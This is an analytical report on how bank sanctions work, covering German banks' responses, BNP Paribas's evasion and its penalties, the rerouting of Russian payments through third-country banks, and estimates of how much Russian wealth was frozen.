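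The study covers 11 cases in which the EU imposed financial sanctions on people or organisations in a country, either to carry out a UN decision or on its own initiative. Like the TARGET2 study of Russian banks, it uses difference-in-differences, but it compares each bank's assets in newly sanctioned countries with its assets elsewhere. It also compares banks active in the same country in the same month, so that a local recession isn't mistaken for an effect of sanctions.

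| Group of German banks | Change in assets in sanctioned countries |
|---|---|
| All | −24% |
| Offices in Germany | −38% |
| Foreign branches and subsidiaries | No clear change |
| Offices in FATF member countries, including Germany | −27% |
| Branches and subsidiaries outside the FATF | +66% |

The 66 percent increase involved little money. At the end of 2015, affiliates outside the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, held only 2.6 percent of what all foreign affiliates had in sanctioned countries. If all the affiliates held €100 million there, those outside the FATF would have held €2.6 million, and their increase would have been about €1 million. Foreign affiliates as a whole showed no clear change, which matters more because they always held at least a third as much in sanctioned countries as their parent banks did, and in 2006 they held more than the parents.

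The data also cover lending within each banking group from 2009 onward. German parents tended to send more money to affiliates that had started doing business in a sanctioned country.

This does not prove that the banks broke the law. The reports don't name borrowers, so a new loan might have gone to a listed arms dealer or to an ordinary cement factory. Efing and colleagues suggest that banks may have moved lawful business abroad to avoid the paperwork at home. The version of their study published in 2023, *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues), puts the fall in lending from Germany at about 37 percent. The law also differed from place to place, because EU sanctions bind the foreign branches of EU companies but not, as a rule, subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In some cases affiliates lent more because the host country had no such sanctions.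 But *Freeze!* reports that affiliates also lent more from countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany, if those countries had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. Different laws can't explain that part of the increase, though lighter paperwork still might.

### Did the penalties change what banks do?

Early penalties against other banks had little effect on BNP. In December 2005 American authorities fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million for similar conduct. The next month, BNP's compliance staff in Paris discussed whether their bank could also be penalized, and one wrote that a risk they had thought non-existent was "becoming a little less so". BNP continued its business with Sudan for another year and a half. It also continued its Iranian payments after the Lloyds and Credit Suisse settlements of 2009.

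The sums may explain why. If BNP stood to gain $70 million and expected a penalty of $80 million, evasion was profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was nearly 90 percent, as the bank judged it. With a $9 billion penalty, even a 1 percent chance would make evasion unprofitable on average. But the people who decide whether to evade sanctions don't pay the penalty. James Comey, then director of the FBI, pointed out that the $9 billion belonged to BNP's shareholders.

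Other banks did pull back. In December 2005, the month ABN AMRO was fined, Credit Suisse decided to leave sanctioned countries, though its settlement does not say the fine was the reason. By 2012, the American branch of a German bank was researching who owned BNP's client in Dubai and refusing the client's payment. Cyrus Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, said in 2014 that his office's seven big sanctions cases had fundamentally changed how all banks did business. He was describing his own work, and there is no count of banks that still evade sanctions undetected.

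The behaviour of European banks in 2022 is better evidence because it wasn't drawn from a list of successful prosecutions. Euro payments to and from the first Russian banks excluded from SWIFT fell by about 99 percent before the ban took effect, when many of those payments were still legal under EU law. Fear of American penalties probably contributed, as did the war, the coming ban and public opinion, but no study has separated their effects.

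When one bank withdraws, its customers may move to another. In 2003, Lloyds decided to stop clearing dollars for Iranian banks, and nearly all of them moved to Credit Suisse, which did not ask why. The number of Iranian dollar payments Credit Suisse handled rose from about 49,000 in 2002 to nearly 200,000 in 2005. Lloyds' decision reduced its own risk but probably did little to reduce Iran's access to dollars while Credit Suisse was willing to take the business.

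Large penalties also give banks a reason to turn away lawful customers. A bank might earn a few hundred dollars on a legal payment to a sanctioned country, and checking the payment could cost more than that, even before counting the possible cost of a mistake. The German figures fit this explanation. EU sanctions usually name only a few people and organisations, yet banks in Germany cut their assets in the sanctioned country as a whole by 38 percent. If the listed parties had accounted for 10 percent of those assets, at least 28 points of the fall would have come from everyone else.

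The true share is unknown, and it would be smaller where the listed parties included a country's largest banks or companies. The study also cannot show that fines caused the cuts, because it did not test the effect of penalties and its data end in 2015, the year after BNP's plea. Credit Suisse's experience suggests that banks can also encourage concealment by refusing lawful business. Its staff expected the Bank of New York to reject even legal Iranian payments, so they had a reason to hide those too.

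## Did money reach Russia through banks in third countries?

Russian companies kept paying for imports and collecting export income through banks in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, and much of this business was legal. In December 2023 the United States began threatening foreign banks that handled some of it. Many banks then refused or delayed Russian payments, which closed some of the easiest routes and made others more expensive. The trade continued, and in 2026 Russian companies were still paying intermediaries to get money to China.

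### When a payment breaks the law

Suppose a Turkish factory sells $1 million of refrigerators to a Moscow shop that banks with VTB, whose assets the US and EU have frozen. Turkey has not joined the Western sanctions. If the shop pays in roubles, VTB credits the Moscow rouble account of the factory's Turkish bank, which then pays the factory in lira. The payment does not break US or EU law because no American or European takes part.

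If the shop pays in dollars, the money has to pass through a bank in New York, which must block it. A Turkish bank that hid VTB's name to get the payment through would be doing what BNP Paribas did. If the factory sold restricted American microchips instead of refrigerators, the sale could break US export controls whatever currency the shop paid in.

Koning (2024), who writes about payments, points out that ordinary US sanctions, called primary sanctions, apply only to US actors. Secondary sanctions are threats against everyone else, and according to Mondaq they can apply even if a deal involves no dollars and no Americans. The Turkish bank in the rouble example has broken no American law, but the US government could still close its account in New York.

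Trade figures therefore can't show how much sanctions-breaking there was. A rise in Turkish exports to Russia might consist of refrigerators, microchips or both.

### Yuan, roubles and payments that never cross the border

China was the largest alternative from the start. Jiao and Wei estimate that after the first SWIFT exclusions in 2022, customers of the excluded Russian banks bought 24 percent less from the EU and 53 percent less from the United States, but only about 5 percent less from China. China's largest banks also lent Russia billions of dollars' worth of yuan as Western banks left, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

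Until mid-2024, Russian exports paid for in yuan were worth more than everything Russia shipped directly to China, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*'s summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Some buyers in other countries must therefore have paid in yuan too.

Other payments went through small local banks that kept accounts for Russian banks in the local currency, or through the Russian banks' own branches in Asia. Some sellers used front companies. In one case, the US government said that a Russian gold producer's employee and a Hong Kong associate had used companies in Hong Kong and the UAE to turn gold sales into ordinary money and cryptocurrency. The producer was already on OFAC's list.

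Companies can also settle debts without sending money abroad. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company 10 million yuan, and a Russian machine shop owes a Chinese toolmaker the same amount. The refinery can pay the toolmaker and the machine shop can pay the oil company, which settles both debts. Russian and Chinese officials had been working on "regional clearing platforms" that appear to use this principle to pay for sensitive goods, according to Willkie (2025), a law firm's summary of OFAC's findings. OFAC sanctioned 15 entities and one individual for their part in the platforms in January 2025.

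By the summer of 2026, the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22 percent, half its mid-2024 peak, while the rouble's share reached a record 69.7 percent in June. A Russian exporter paid in roubles no longer needs a Chinese bank to send it yuan, but its customer still has to obtain roubles. Russian importers still need yuan to pay Chinese suppliers who won't take roubles. By the end of 2025, Russia was spending more yuan in countries other than China than it earned in them.

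### How Washington threatened foreign banks

President Biden signed the first order on 22 December 2023. The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), lets the Treasury punish a foreign bank for either of two things:

- handling a significant transaction for someone the United States has listed for working in Russian technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing
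- handling a significant transaction, or providing any service, that involves Russia's military-industrial base, including the supply of certain goods

The Treasury can then restrict or close the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, or block all its property there. The order's definition of a bank also covers insurers, card operators and dealers in precious metals.

Many US secondary sanctions apply only if the foreigner acted "knowingly", according to Mondaq, but this order has no such condition. It also lets the Treasury act against a bank without warning it first, on the grounds that people can move money instantly and a warning would make the measure useless.

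At first the threat to foreign banks was fairly narrow. The Treasury's list of people and companies supporting the defence industry had around 1,200 names, according to Koning, and foreign banks could still serve other sanctioned Russians. A Chinese bank might handle a clothing importer's payment from Sberbank without much risk, because Sberbank was sanctioned as a bank, not as an arms supplier.

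OFAC removed this distinction on 12 June 2024 by redefining the military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under the main order against Russia. The U.S. Treasury's *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy* named VTB and Sberbank as examples. On the same day, OFAC added the foreign addresses of five Russian institutions to its list, including offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Mumbai, New Delhi and Bishkek. The parent institutions were already under sanctions, so the addresses mainly helped other banks recognise the offices.

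Foreign banks could still process payments for food, farming, medicine, energy and telecommunications. OFAC (2024) said these banks risked sanctions if they removed customers' names from payment messages or offered clients a less transparent way to pay.

Energy had also protected Gazprombank, the main channel for payments for Russian gas since March 2022. The United States didn't block it until 21 November 2024, almost three years into the war. Kaniecki, Chang and colleagues report in *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank, Continues to Target Russian Financial Sector* (2024) that OFAC accused the bank of helping Russia buy military equipment and pay its soldiers. OFAC listed more than 50 other internationally connected Russian banks the same day. Fried, a former US diplomat, explained at the time that any foreign bank dealing with Gazprombank now risked secondary sanctions.

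OFAC had not yet added Gazprombank to its general energy licence, so it was unclear whether foreign banks would keep handling gas payments through Gazprombank. A separate licence covered Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's Far East, until June 2025.

OFAC also warned foreign banks not to join SPFS, the Russian central bank's messaging system. It considers a bank that joins to be working in Russia's financial sector, which is enough to put the bank on the sanctions list. SPFS had 177 foreign participants in April 2025, but without a count from before the warning, it is hard to tell whether banks left or stopped joining.

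### What is in force in late 2026

The EU began punishing third-country banks later than the United States started threatening them, but it has added names regularly since 2025.

| Date | Authority | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | US | Threatens foreign banks that deal with Russia's defence industry |
| 12 June 2024 | US | Extends the threat to dealings with anyone blocked under the main Russia order |
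| 24 June 2024 | EU | Gives itself the power to ban dealings with third-country banks connected to SPFS |
| 21 November 2024 | US | Blocks Gazprombank and more than 50 other Russian banks |
| 15 January 2025 | US | Blocks Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan |
| Summer 2025 | EU | Targets two small Chinese banks |
| 12 November 2025 | EU | Bans dealings with eight institutions in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, the UAE and Hong Kong |
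| 23 April 2026 | EU | Removes five third-country banks and adds four |
| July 2026 | EU | Adds four more |

The American sanctions programme that the 2023 order amended was still running in 2026. In June, the threat of US sanctions was still slowing payments between China and Russia, according to Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*

The EU's bans forbid European companies and banks to do business with a listed bank. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, describes the eight institutions in the October 2025 package as banks and oil traders, and reports that the EU listed another four banks in Belarus and Kazakhstan for taking part in alternative payment systems with Russia. The ban on the eight began on 12 November, according to El Balad, an Arabic news site relaying Russian state media. If that date is right, their customers had at least 12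 days to make other arrangements, whereas the American order allows for no notice.

The four banks added in April were Keremet and Capital Bank of Central Asia in Kyrgyzstan, Yelo Bank in Azerbaijan and Joint Development Bank in Laos, according to Delo.ua, a Ukrainian business site. The EU also stopped exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan because traders might send them on to Russia. This was the first time it had used its power to restrict trade with a whole country for that reason, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’ energy trade loopholes*.

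The July package banned dealings with four non-Russian banks, including a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS. It also froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks*. On 16 November the EU froze the assets of nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial institutions, according to Report.az's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026).

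A week later the European Commission proposed banning dealings with about 60 more Russian banks and removing them from SWIFT. Its plan also covers payment networks in third countries, according to Report.az's *EU proposes 22nd sanctions package targeting Russian banks and energy* (2026). The plan was still a proposal as of late November.

### What the banks did

The first American order had an effect within weeks, before OFAC had punished any bank under it. The blog Moneyness (2024) reports that Turkish banks halted Russian transactions for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers. It also reports that Turkish exports to Russia were 39 percent lower in January 2024 than a year earlier and were still falling in June.

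A comparison with the previous January can't separate the banks' response from changes in demand. But IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success* reports that seven people familiar with the matter told Reuters the threat had disrupted or slowed payments. They described problems with payments for both Turkish exports and Russian oil, although the United States had not meant to stop the oil trade.

Cleary Gottlieb reports that banks in China, the UAE and Central Asia also delayed or refused Russian payments, and that in some cases Chinese banks cut off Russian banks altogether. After the June 2024 widening, payments to China froze or took months, banks returned transfers, and large Chinese banks began refusing Russian customers' transactions, according to 24 Chasa's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

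The yuan's share of Russian export payments started falling at about the same time, but Chinese banks' fears may not have been the only cause. On the day the United States widened the threat, it also blocked the Moscow Exchange, which runs Russia's largest public currency market, and that may have made yuan harder to get.

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, said in June 2026 that the switch to roubles and yuan had formally happened but that the payment system had gaps. In remarks published by Gazeta.ru, a Russian news site, he said that payment routes had become many times more complicated and needed extra intermediary banks because Chinese banks had to avoid secondary sanctions. His account is useful evidence because a Russian state banker has little reason to exaggerate the success of American sanctions.

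STT Logistics, a transport company, estimates that a payment to China costs a Russian importer 15 to 20 percent of the sum, including commissions and intermediaries' fees. That rate can't be typical of all Russian trade. Re: Russia estimates that trade through alternative channels is worth $700 billion or more, and 15 percent of that would be over $100 billion. Large oil companies presumably pay a far lower rate than small importers.

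### Why small banks kept the business

A large bank has much more to lose from handling Russian payments than a small one. A big Chinese bank might earn $20 million a year from Russian payments and $2 billion from business that depends on dollars. If it sees a 2 percent chance each year of losing its American accounts, the expected loss is $40 million, twice what the Russian business earns. A small bank near the Russian border might earn $3 million from Russian payments and $100,000 from dollar business, so it could afford to lose its dollar account.

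When Biden signed the first order, the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said that major banks in China, Turkey and the UAE had largely tried to avoid breaching US sanctions. In its 2024 advisory, OFAC singled out small and medium-sized banks in countries that trade heavily with Russia as a particularly high risk. One of its examples is a bank that opens an office in Russia and advertises in Russian-language media to win customers whom more cautious banks have turned away.

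A lawyer quoted in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* doubted that the threat of secondary sanctions would deter banks unwilling to follow US sanctions. She said the real test was whether OFAC would start listing foreign banks.

In January 2025, almost 13 months after the first order, OFAC listed Keremet Bank. OFAC accused the bank of working with Russian officials and Promsvyazbank since at least the summer of 2024 on a scheme to evade sanctions. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the scheme involved payments linked to Russia's military industry.

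Six days after the listing, Keremet's Visa cards worked only at the bank's own terminals and cash machines, according to Interfax (2025). Customers could therefore no longer use them abroad or in most Kyrgyz shops, but they could still collect their money at a branch or move it to cards on Kyrgyzstan's national payment system. A listing can hurt a small bank considerably even if the bank does little business in dollars.

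The two Chinese banks that the EU targeted in 2025, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, were also small, and both are in a province that borders Russia. The EU took them off its list in April 2026, less than a year later, saying they had acted to close loopholes and stop activity that could help evade sanctions. It also removed three Tajik banks. The banks or their regulators evidently valued access to Europe. But the payments may not have stopped, because customers could have moved to another bank, as Iranian banks did when Lloyds turned them away.

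### Closed channels or costly detours?

If the threat closed important channels, Russia's imports of machinery and electronics should have fallen and stayed down. If it mainly raised costs until new channels formed, those imports should have dipped and then recovered, and the extra cost should have shrunk as new banks replaced those that withdrew. The Turkish figures for early 2024 are consistent with both explanations because they cover only the first few months.

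GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* argues that the threat of secondary sanctions failed because large developing countries' trade with Russia kept growing for months afterwards. Much of its evidence is a steady rise in Russian fuel exports to China, India, Turkey and Brazil. But the United States had deliberately left energy payments alone, so rising oil sales are weak evidence of whether a Russian factory could still pay for Chinese machine tools.

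Newer evidence shows that payments moved through other routes. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a small, little-known Chinese bank had become a hub for hidden payments worth billions between Russia and Iran, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews. The same month, Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026), in *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, traced money bound for China to Sadovod, a 160-acre market in the Russian capital. Crypto exchanges offered another route. The EU has also had to list banks as far away as Laos, which suggests that the business kept moving.

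But the extra costs have lasted longer than a simple period of adjustment would explain. Two years after the June 2024 widening of sanctions, Sberbank was still describing gaps in the system, and the yuan had not recovered its share of export payments. The evidence therefore suggests that cross-border payments have remained possible but at a lasting higher cost, although many Russian companies do seem to have lost the ability to send yuan directly through a large Chinese bank.

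Small importers were probably hit hardest. An oil company can spread the cost of a new payment route over hundreds of millions of dollars in payments, while a workshop that needs a $20,000 part may give up on buying it.

### Trade income is not escaped money

The value of this trade doesn't measure how much money escaped a freeze, because the totals count the same money again each time a company earns it back and spends it, as with the payments that BNP Paribas processed. Most of the money also didn't belong to Russians before the trade, so there was nothing to freeze. When a Russian company sells fertiliser to Brazil, for example, the money it receives belonged to Brazilian farmers until they paid.

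Russia's trade moved into yuan and roubles, but the central bank's frozen reserves stayed where they were, and payments through banks in Bishkek or Shanghai could not release them.

Trade can still make up for some of what a freeze takes away. If Russia earned $400 billion from exports in a year and spent $300 billion on imports, it could save the remaining $100 billion where Western governments can't reach it, even though the amount frozen would stay the same.

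Rerouted money has escaped a freeze only if the target already owned it and moved it out of reach. For example, a Russian bank might have emptied a euro account in January 2022 and later spent the money in China. Trade data would not distinguish that purchase from one paid for with oil income earned the month before.

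## What share of the targeted wealth was frozen?

By March 2023, governments had frozen about $66 billion of private Russian assets. That was between 4 and 17 percent of what Russia's rich were thought to own, depending on the estimate of their wealth and whether it includes assets in Russia. Many of those people were never on a sanctions list, so the share for listed people must be higher, and could be a sixth of their foreign wealth or more than half. By comparison, the allies immobilised about half of the Russian central bank's reserves.

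The share is the value that governments froze divided by the value they targeted. For thousands of listed people and companies, both numbers are uncertain, but the second is much less certain. Banks must tell governments what they have frozen. The EU has also required listed people to report their assets there since July 2022, and Britain introduced a similar duty in December 2023, but someone who is hiding an asset is unlikely to report it.

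Private wealth and central-bank reserves need separate calculations because the reserves are much larger. Eunews (2025) reports that €228 billion was frozen in the EU, made up of about €28 billion in private assets and more than €200 billion belonging to the central bank. Treating the whole sum as oligarchs' money overstates their frozen wealth about eightfold.

### What governments have counted

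The broadest totals come from the Russian Elites, Proxies and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force, which several Western governments and Japan set up in March 2022 to find sanctioned Russians' property. The U.S. Treasury's *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Joint Statement* (2022) reported that members had frozen more than $30 billion by June 2022. The Treasury's *Joint Statement from the REPO Task Force* (2023) put the total at more than $58 billion the following March.

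*REPO Task Force* (Pingen, 2022) does not list Switzerland as a member. Switzerland had frozen 7.5 billion francs, about $8 billion, by late November 2022, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a statement from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's sanctions authority. Adding that to the task force's $58 billion gives the $66 billion.

The task force's totals are now old, but some of its members and Switzerland have published newer ones:

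| Place | Amount | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over €28 billion | June 2025 | Private assets of listed people and organisations |
| UK, annual review | £22.5 billion | 2024 | Russia-related assets with a definite value, in the UK or held abroad under UK law |
| UK, running total | £28.7 billion | February 2022 to May 2025 | All Russia-related assets reported, at their value when frozen |
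| Switzerland | 8.5 billion francs | June 2026 | Financial assets only |
| Jersey | Over $7 billion | April 2022 | Assets suspected of links to Roman Abramovich |

Both British figures come from OFSI. Its £37 billion total for all sanctions programmes is sometimes more prominent, but it includes £13 billion of Libyan assets. The Jersey figure comes from a court order against assets suspected of belonging to one man, so it is not directly comparable with the others. It could also overlap with them.

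The EU, Swiss and annual British figures add up to a little over $70 billion at recent exchange rates, excluding the United States, Canada and Japan. That is close enough to $66 billion to suggest that the true total is in the tens of billions, but the sum is unreliable for several reasons.

### Counting the same money twice, or not at all

Adding up countries' totals for frozen assets can count the same money twice. Suppose a listed man owns a Luxembourg company whose only asset is €100 million in a Belgian bank. Luxembourg might record his shares as worth €100 million while Belgium records a €100 million deposit. The two figures add up to €200 million, although he has lost the use of only €100 million. Britain's totals can also overlap with other countries' totals because they include assets abroad that are subject to UK law. If a British bank holds a listed man's deposit in Frankfurt,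 both Britain and Germany may count it.

Company assets can inflate the frozen total even without double counting. If a sanctioned man owns 60 percent of a company with €1 billion in the bank, the bank has to freeze all of it, even though the other owners may not be under sanctions. The total rises by €1 billion, but a rich list would credit him with only his €600 million share. Dividing the amount frozen by his fortune on that list would therefore give 167 percent.

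The $66 billion probably overstates what governments froze from rich individuals, because the sanctions lists also include banks and state companies. By October 2022 the EU's sanctions covered 1,350 people and organisations, according to Report.az's *EU freezes Russian assets worth €17.5B* (2022). Money frozen at a listed bank's European subsidiary may count toward the same total as an oligarch's savings, and none of the published totals separates the two.

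Official totals leave out some frozen assets. Switzerland had blocked 14 properties, as well as sports cars, works of art, furniture and musical instruments, by June 2026, but the 8.5 billion francs does not include them, according to Fakti.bg's *The amount of frozen Russian assets in Switzerland has tripled*. (The headline is wrong, since the total rose by about 15 percent in a year.) OFSI (2023) explains that Britain's annual review leaves out anything with only an approximate value, which may include the contents of safe-deposit boxes.

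The task force listed its $58 billion separately from luxury homes and other luxury goods worth "many billions of dollars". It is unclear whether the $58 billion includes them. If it does not, and they were worth $10 billion, the total would be $76 billion, which would raise the top of the range from 17 percent to 19 percent.

Frozen assets also change in value, so the total can fall without any money escaping. The Swiss total fell from 7.5 billion francs at the end of 2022 to 5.8 billion a year later, and SECO's *Ukraine* (2024) attributes the drop to losses on securities.

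Britain avoids this in its running total by recording each asset at its value when it was frozen, but the total still includes money that has since been legally released. OFSI therefore expects the total to be higher than the assets' current value.

The EU's early figures are inconsistent. In April 2022 the Commission announced that EU countries had frozen €29.5 billion, although only about half of them had sent in data, Kyiv Post reported. That October a Commission spokesman said the total had risen from about €6.7 billion in April to €17.5 billion.

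The first figure included Belarusian assets, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of almost €23 billion. Some countries may have reported payments they had stopped as well as property they had frozen. Kaca lists €10 billion for Belgium that spring under "deposits and transactions", about two-thirds of the combined national totals she could find. The €12 billion drop between the April and October announcements probably came from the way countries counted, so it would probably be wrong to treat it as money that escaped.

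### Why the totals grew

The task force's total nearly doubled between June 2022 and March 2023, while governments kept adding names to their sanctions lists. Freezing a newly listed person's assets raises the total even if banks take as long as before, so the increase doesn't show that banks had become faster. The EU's list had 877 people in early April 2022 and over 2,700 people and organisations by 2026, according to the European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*.

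Adding names to the sanctions list does not always freeze much more money. An earlier version of the European Commission's page cited over 2,500 names and the same total of "more than €28 billion". Many of the people on the list are officers, politicians and propagandists with little property in the West. TRENDS MENA reported that in 2022 the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, said the €17 billion frozen by then belonged to 90 people. That is an average of almost €190 million each.

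Switzerland has published the most useful explanation of a change in its total. It rose from 5.8 billion francs at the end of 2023 to 7.4 billion in March 2025. TASS's *Russian assets blocked in Switzerland reach $8.4 bln* (2025), a Russian state news agency's report of a SECO briefing, breaks down the difference:

| Reason for the change | Million francs |
|---|---|
| A completed investigation | +1,700 |
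| Higher value of assets already frozen | +320 |
| New listings | +130 |
| Official approvals | −510 |
| Net change | +1,640 |

The items match SECO's totals, which is reassuring given the source. The investigation accounted for almost four-fifths of the gross increase, and new listings for only 6 percent. SECO did not disclose what the investigation was about. But if the assets belonged to people listed in 2022, the authorities took up to three years to find or freeze them, and the rise in the total showed how slow the process was.

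The same may be true of Germany, which reported only €95 million in the spring of 2022 and €2.2 billion later that year. New listings account for part of that rise, and much of the rest probably came as officials learned how to search.

The British figures are harder to interpret. The annual review's figure for Russia rose by £12.3 billion, from £10.2 billion to £22.5 billion, while the running total rose by only about £3.7 billion, from £25.03 billion to £28.7 billion. The two cover slightly different periods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Perhaps firms had put a definite value on assets that earlier reviews left out, or the assets had gained value. It would be wrong to say that Britain froze twice as much Russian money in a year.

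### How much there was to freeze

The most natural comparison is with what listed people owned just before the invasion. Magazines estimate billionaires' fortunes, but most people on the lists are not billionaires, and no official source gives their total wealth.

The Pandora Papers named at least 42 Russian billionaires, who together were worth 15 percent of Russia's GDP in 2021, according to ICIJ, or about $270 billion of a GDP of about $1.8 trillion. At least 12 of the 42 were sanctioned in early 2022. If those 12 were of average wealth for the group, they had about $77 billion between them, which is more than governments had frozen from everyone a year later.

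Rich lists estimate how much a person owns but give little information about where the money is. A steel magnate with $10 billion may have $9 billion of it in shares of a Russian steel company. Western banks can't freeze a steelworks in Russia, so even a perfect freeze might catch only 10 percent of his wealth.

His fortune may also shrink before anyone freezes it. Suppose he owned shares on the London Stock Exchange worth $1 billion in January 2022, and the price fell by 90 percent after the invasion. If a London bank blocked every share in March, it would still report freezing only $100 million, or 10 percent of what the shares were worth in January.

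A second choice is to count only wealth outside Russia. Kaca writes that Russian oligarchs and entrepreneurs had assets of up to $800 billion, and that half to two-thirds were abroad. Her wording is ambiguous. If the $800 billion is everything they owned, $400 billion to $533 billion was abroad. If it is only the foreign part, they owned $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion in total.

The second reading fits the best-known academic estimate. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2017), by the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, puts Russian offshore wealth in 2015 at about 75 percent of national income, or between $800 billion and $1 trillion at that year's exchange rates.

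They estimated this by looking for missing money. Russia has exported more than it has imported in almost every year since the early 1990s, mainly because of oil and gas. A country that does this builds up foreign assets, just as a household that spends less than it earns builds up savings. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year and imports $70 billion. After ten years it should have $300 billion abroad, before any profits or losses. If official statistics show only $100 billion, the other $200 billion is unaccounted for.

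Some explanations are innocent. Foreigners may have earned more on their Russian investments than Russians earned on theirs abroad, and trade statistics contain mistakes. Novokmet and his colleagues allowed for such differences and treated much of the rest as offshore wealth that Russians held outside the official figures. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how much money left unrecorded and what it earned afterwards.

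The estimate also covers far more people than any sanctions list. The method measures a gap in the national accounts, which doesn't show who owns the money. The total therefore includes not only oligarchs' wealth but also a dentist's undeclared savings in Cyprus and the fortune of a businessman who fell out with the Kremlin and moved to London years ago. The figures are also seven years older than the freeze.

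### Inside one sanctioning country

The third choice is to count only the wealth held in countries that imposed sanctions, since only those countries could order a bank to block it. This would be the fairest test of how well the freezes worked, but no such figure exists for the sanctioning countries as a whole.

Switzerland comes closest to having a figure for this share. The Swiss Bankers Association estimated that Russians held 150 to 200 billion francs in Swiss banks, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland has frozen CHF7.5bn in assets under Russia sanctions*. In April 2022 the authorities had frozen 7.5 billion francs, or 4 to 5 percent of that estimate. A Swiss official pointed out at the time that the frozen amount was bound to be a fraction of the total, since just under 900 people were under sanctions.

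A separate rule limiting Russian deposits later gave Swiss authorities a firmer number. By 3 June 2022, they had received reports of 46.1 billion francs in deposits belonging to Russian citizens and to people and companies in Russia. In November, the total frozen was again 7.5 billion francs, equal to 16 percent of the reported deposits. This comparison is rough because the frozen assets include securities as well as deposits.

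The same frozen amount was either about 4 percent or about 16 percent of Russian money in Switzerland that year, depending on which total is used. Neither figure shows how much of listed people's money the Swiss missed. If listed people had only 8 billion francs in the country, banks had frozen nearly all of it, but if they had 40 billion, banks had frozen less than a fifth.

### Calculating the share

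The best available calculation for all the sanctioning countries adds about $8 billion for Switzerland to each of the task force's two totals. Adding the same amount both times is reasonable because Switzerland reported 7.5 billion francs in both April and November 2022.

| Compared with | Estimated value | Frozen by June 2022 ($38 billion) | Frozen by March 2023 ($66 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
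| All their wealth, if $800 billion is only the foreign part | $1.2–1.6 trillion | 2–3% | 4–6% |
| All their wealth, if $800 billion is the total | $800 billion | 5% | 8% |
| Their foreign wealth, if $800 billion is the foreign part | $800 billion | 5% | 8% |
| Their foreign wealth, if $800 billion is the total | $400–533 billion | 7–10% | 12–17% |

The frozen share for March 2023 varies by a factor of four, though every row uses the same frozen sum and the same sentence from Kaca. Her $800 billion is also an upper limit, and if the true number were $600 billion, each percentage would be a third higher.

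The table still compares money frozen from listed people with the wealth of a whole class, most of whom were not listed. Correcting for this means guessing what share of the class's foreign wealth belonged to listed people. Early on, 12 of the 42 billionaires in the Pandora Papers, or 29 percent, were listed. The wealthiest and best-connected were more likely to be targeted, and governments listed more people later, so listed people might have held 30 to 50 percent of the class's foreign wealth by March 2023.

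On that guess, listed people had between $120 billion (30 percent of $400 billion) and $400 billion (50 percent of $800 billion) outside Russia, and the $66 billion would be between 17 and 55 percent of their foreign wealth. The true share could be outside that range, particularly if much of the $66 billion belonged to banks and companies. If a third of it did, the range would fall to between 11 and 37 percent.

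Reported figures show that about 47 percent of the Russian central bank's reserves were frozen. The task force put the immobilised reserves at about $300 billion, and Russia had reported total reserves of $643 billion before the war. In the participating countries, the ban covered everything the central bank held, so the share frozen there was close to 100 percent.

Russia's central bank, like Libya in 2011, held its money in its own name, and most of it was in one place. About €210 billion was in the EU, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). EEAS's *EU sanctions against Russia* puts the total for the EU and its partners at about €260 billion.

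### What happened to the rest

A large part of the unfrozen 83 to 96 percent was never within reach, so it should not be counted as money that escaped. Kaca estimates that a third to a half of oligarchs' assets were in Russia, where Western banks could not have frozen them even with better software. That would be $267 billion to $400 billion if oligarchs owned $800 billion in total.

Some of the targeted wealth was in countries that imposed no sanctions. Kaca names Turkey as a popular place for Russian billionaires to invest, and the United Arab Emirates as one where they registered companies. An apartment that a sanctioned man bought in Dubai in 2015 could not be frozen under the 2022 sanctions, even though he had not bought it to avoid them.

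Other assets were in places that froze oligarchs' wealth but had not sanctioned the assets' owners. In early April 2022 the EU had not yet listed Oleg Deripaska, whom the United States had blocked four years earlier, or Viktor Vekselberg, who had Cypriot citizenship. EU law therefore allowed a German bank to keep serving either man. Both men's fortunes belong in an estimate of oligarchs' wealth, but if the frozen share is low because they were left off the list, that reflects a political decision rather than a freeze that was slow or let money escape.

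Governments also release some frozen money. Swiss authorities approved releases that reduced the country's frozen total by 510 million francs in the period to March 2025, nearly four times as much as new listings added. Britain granted 279 licences under its Russia sanctions in 2024–25. Such licences can allow a listed person to pay for things such as basic needs or legal costs.

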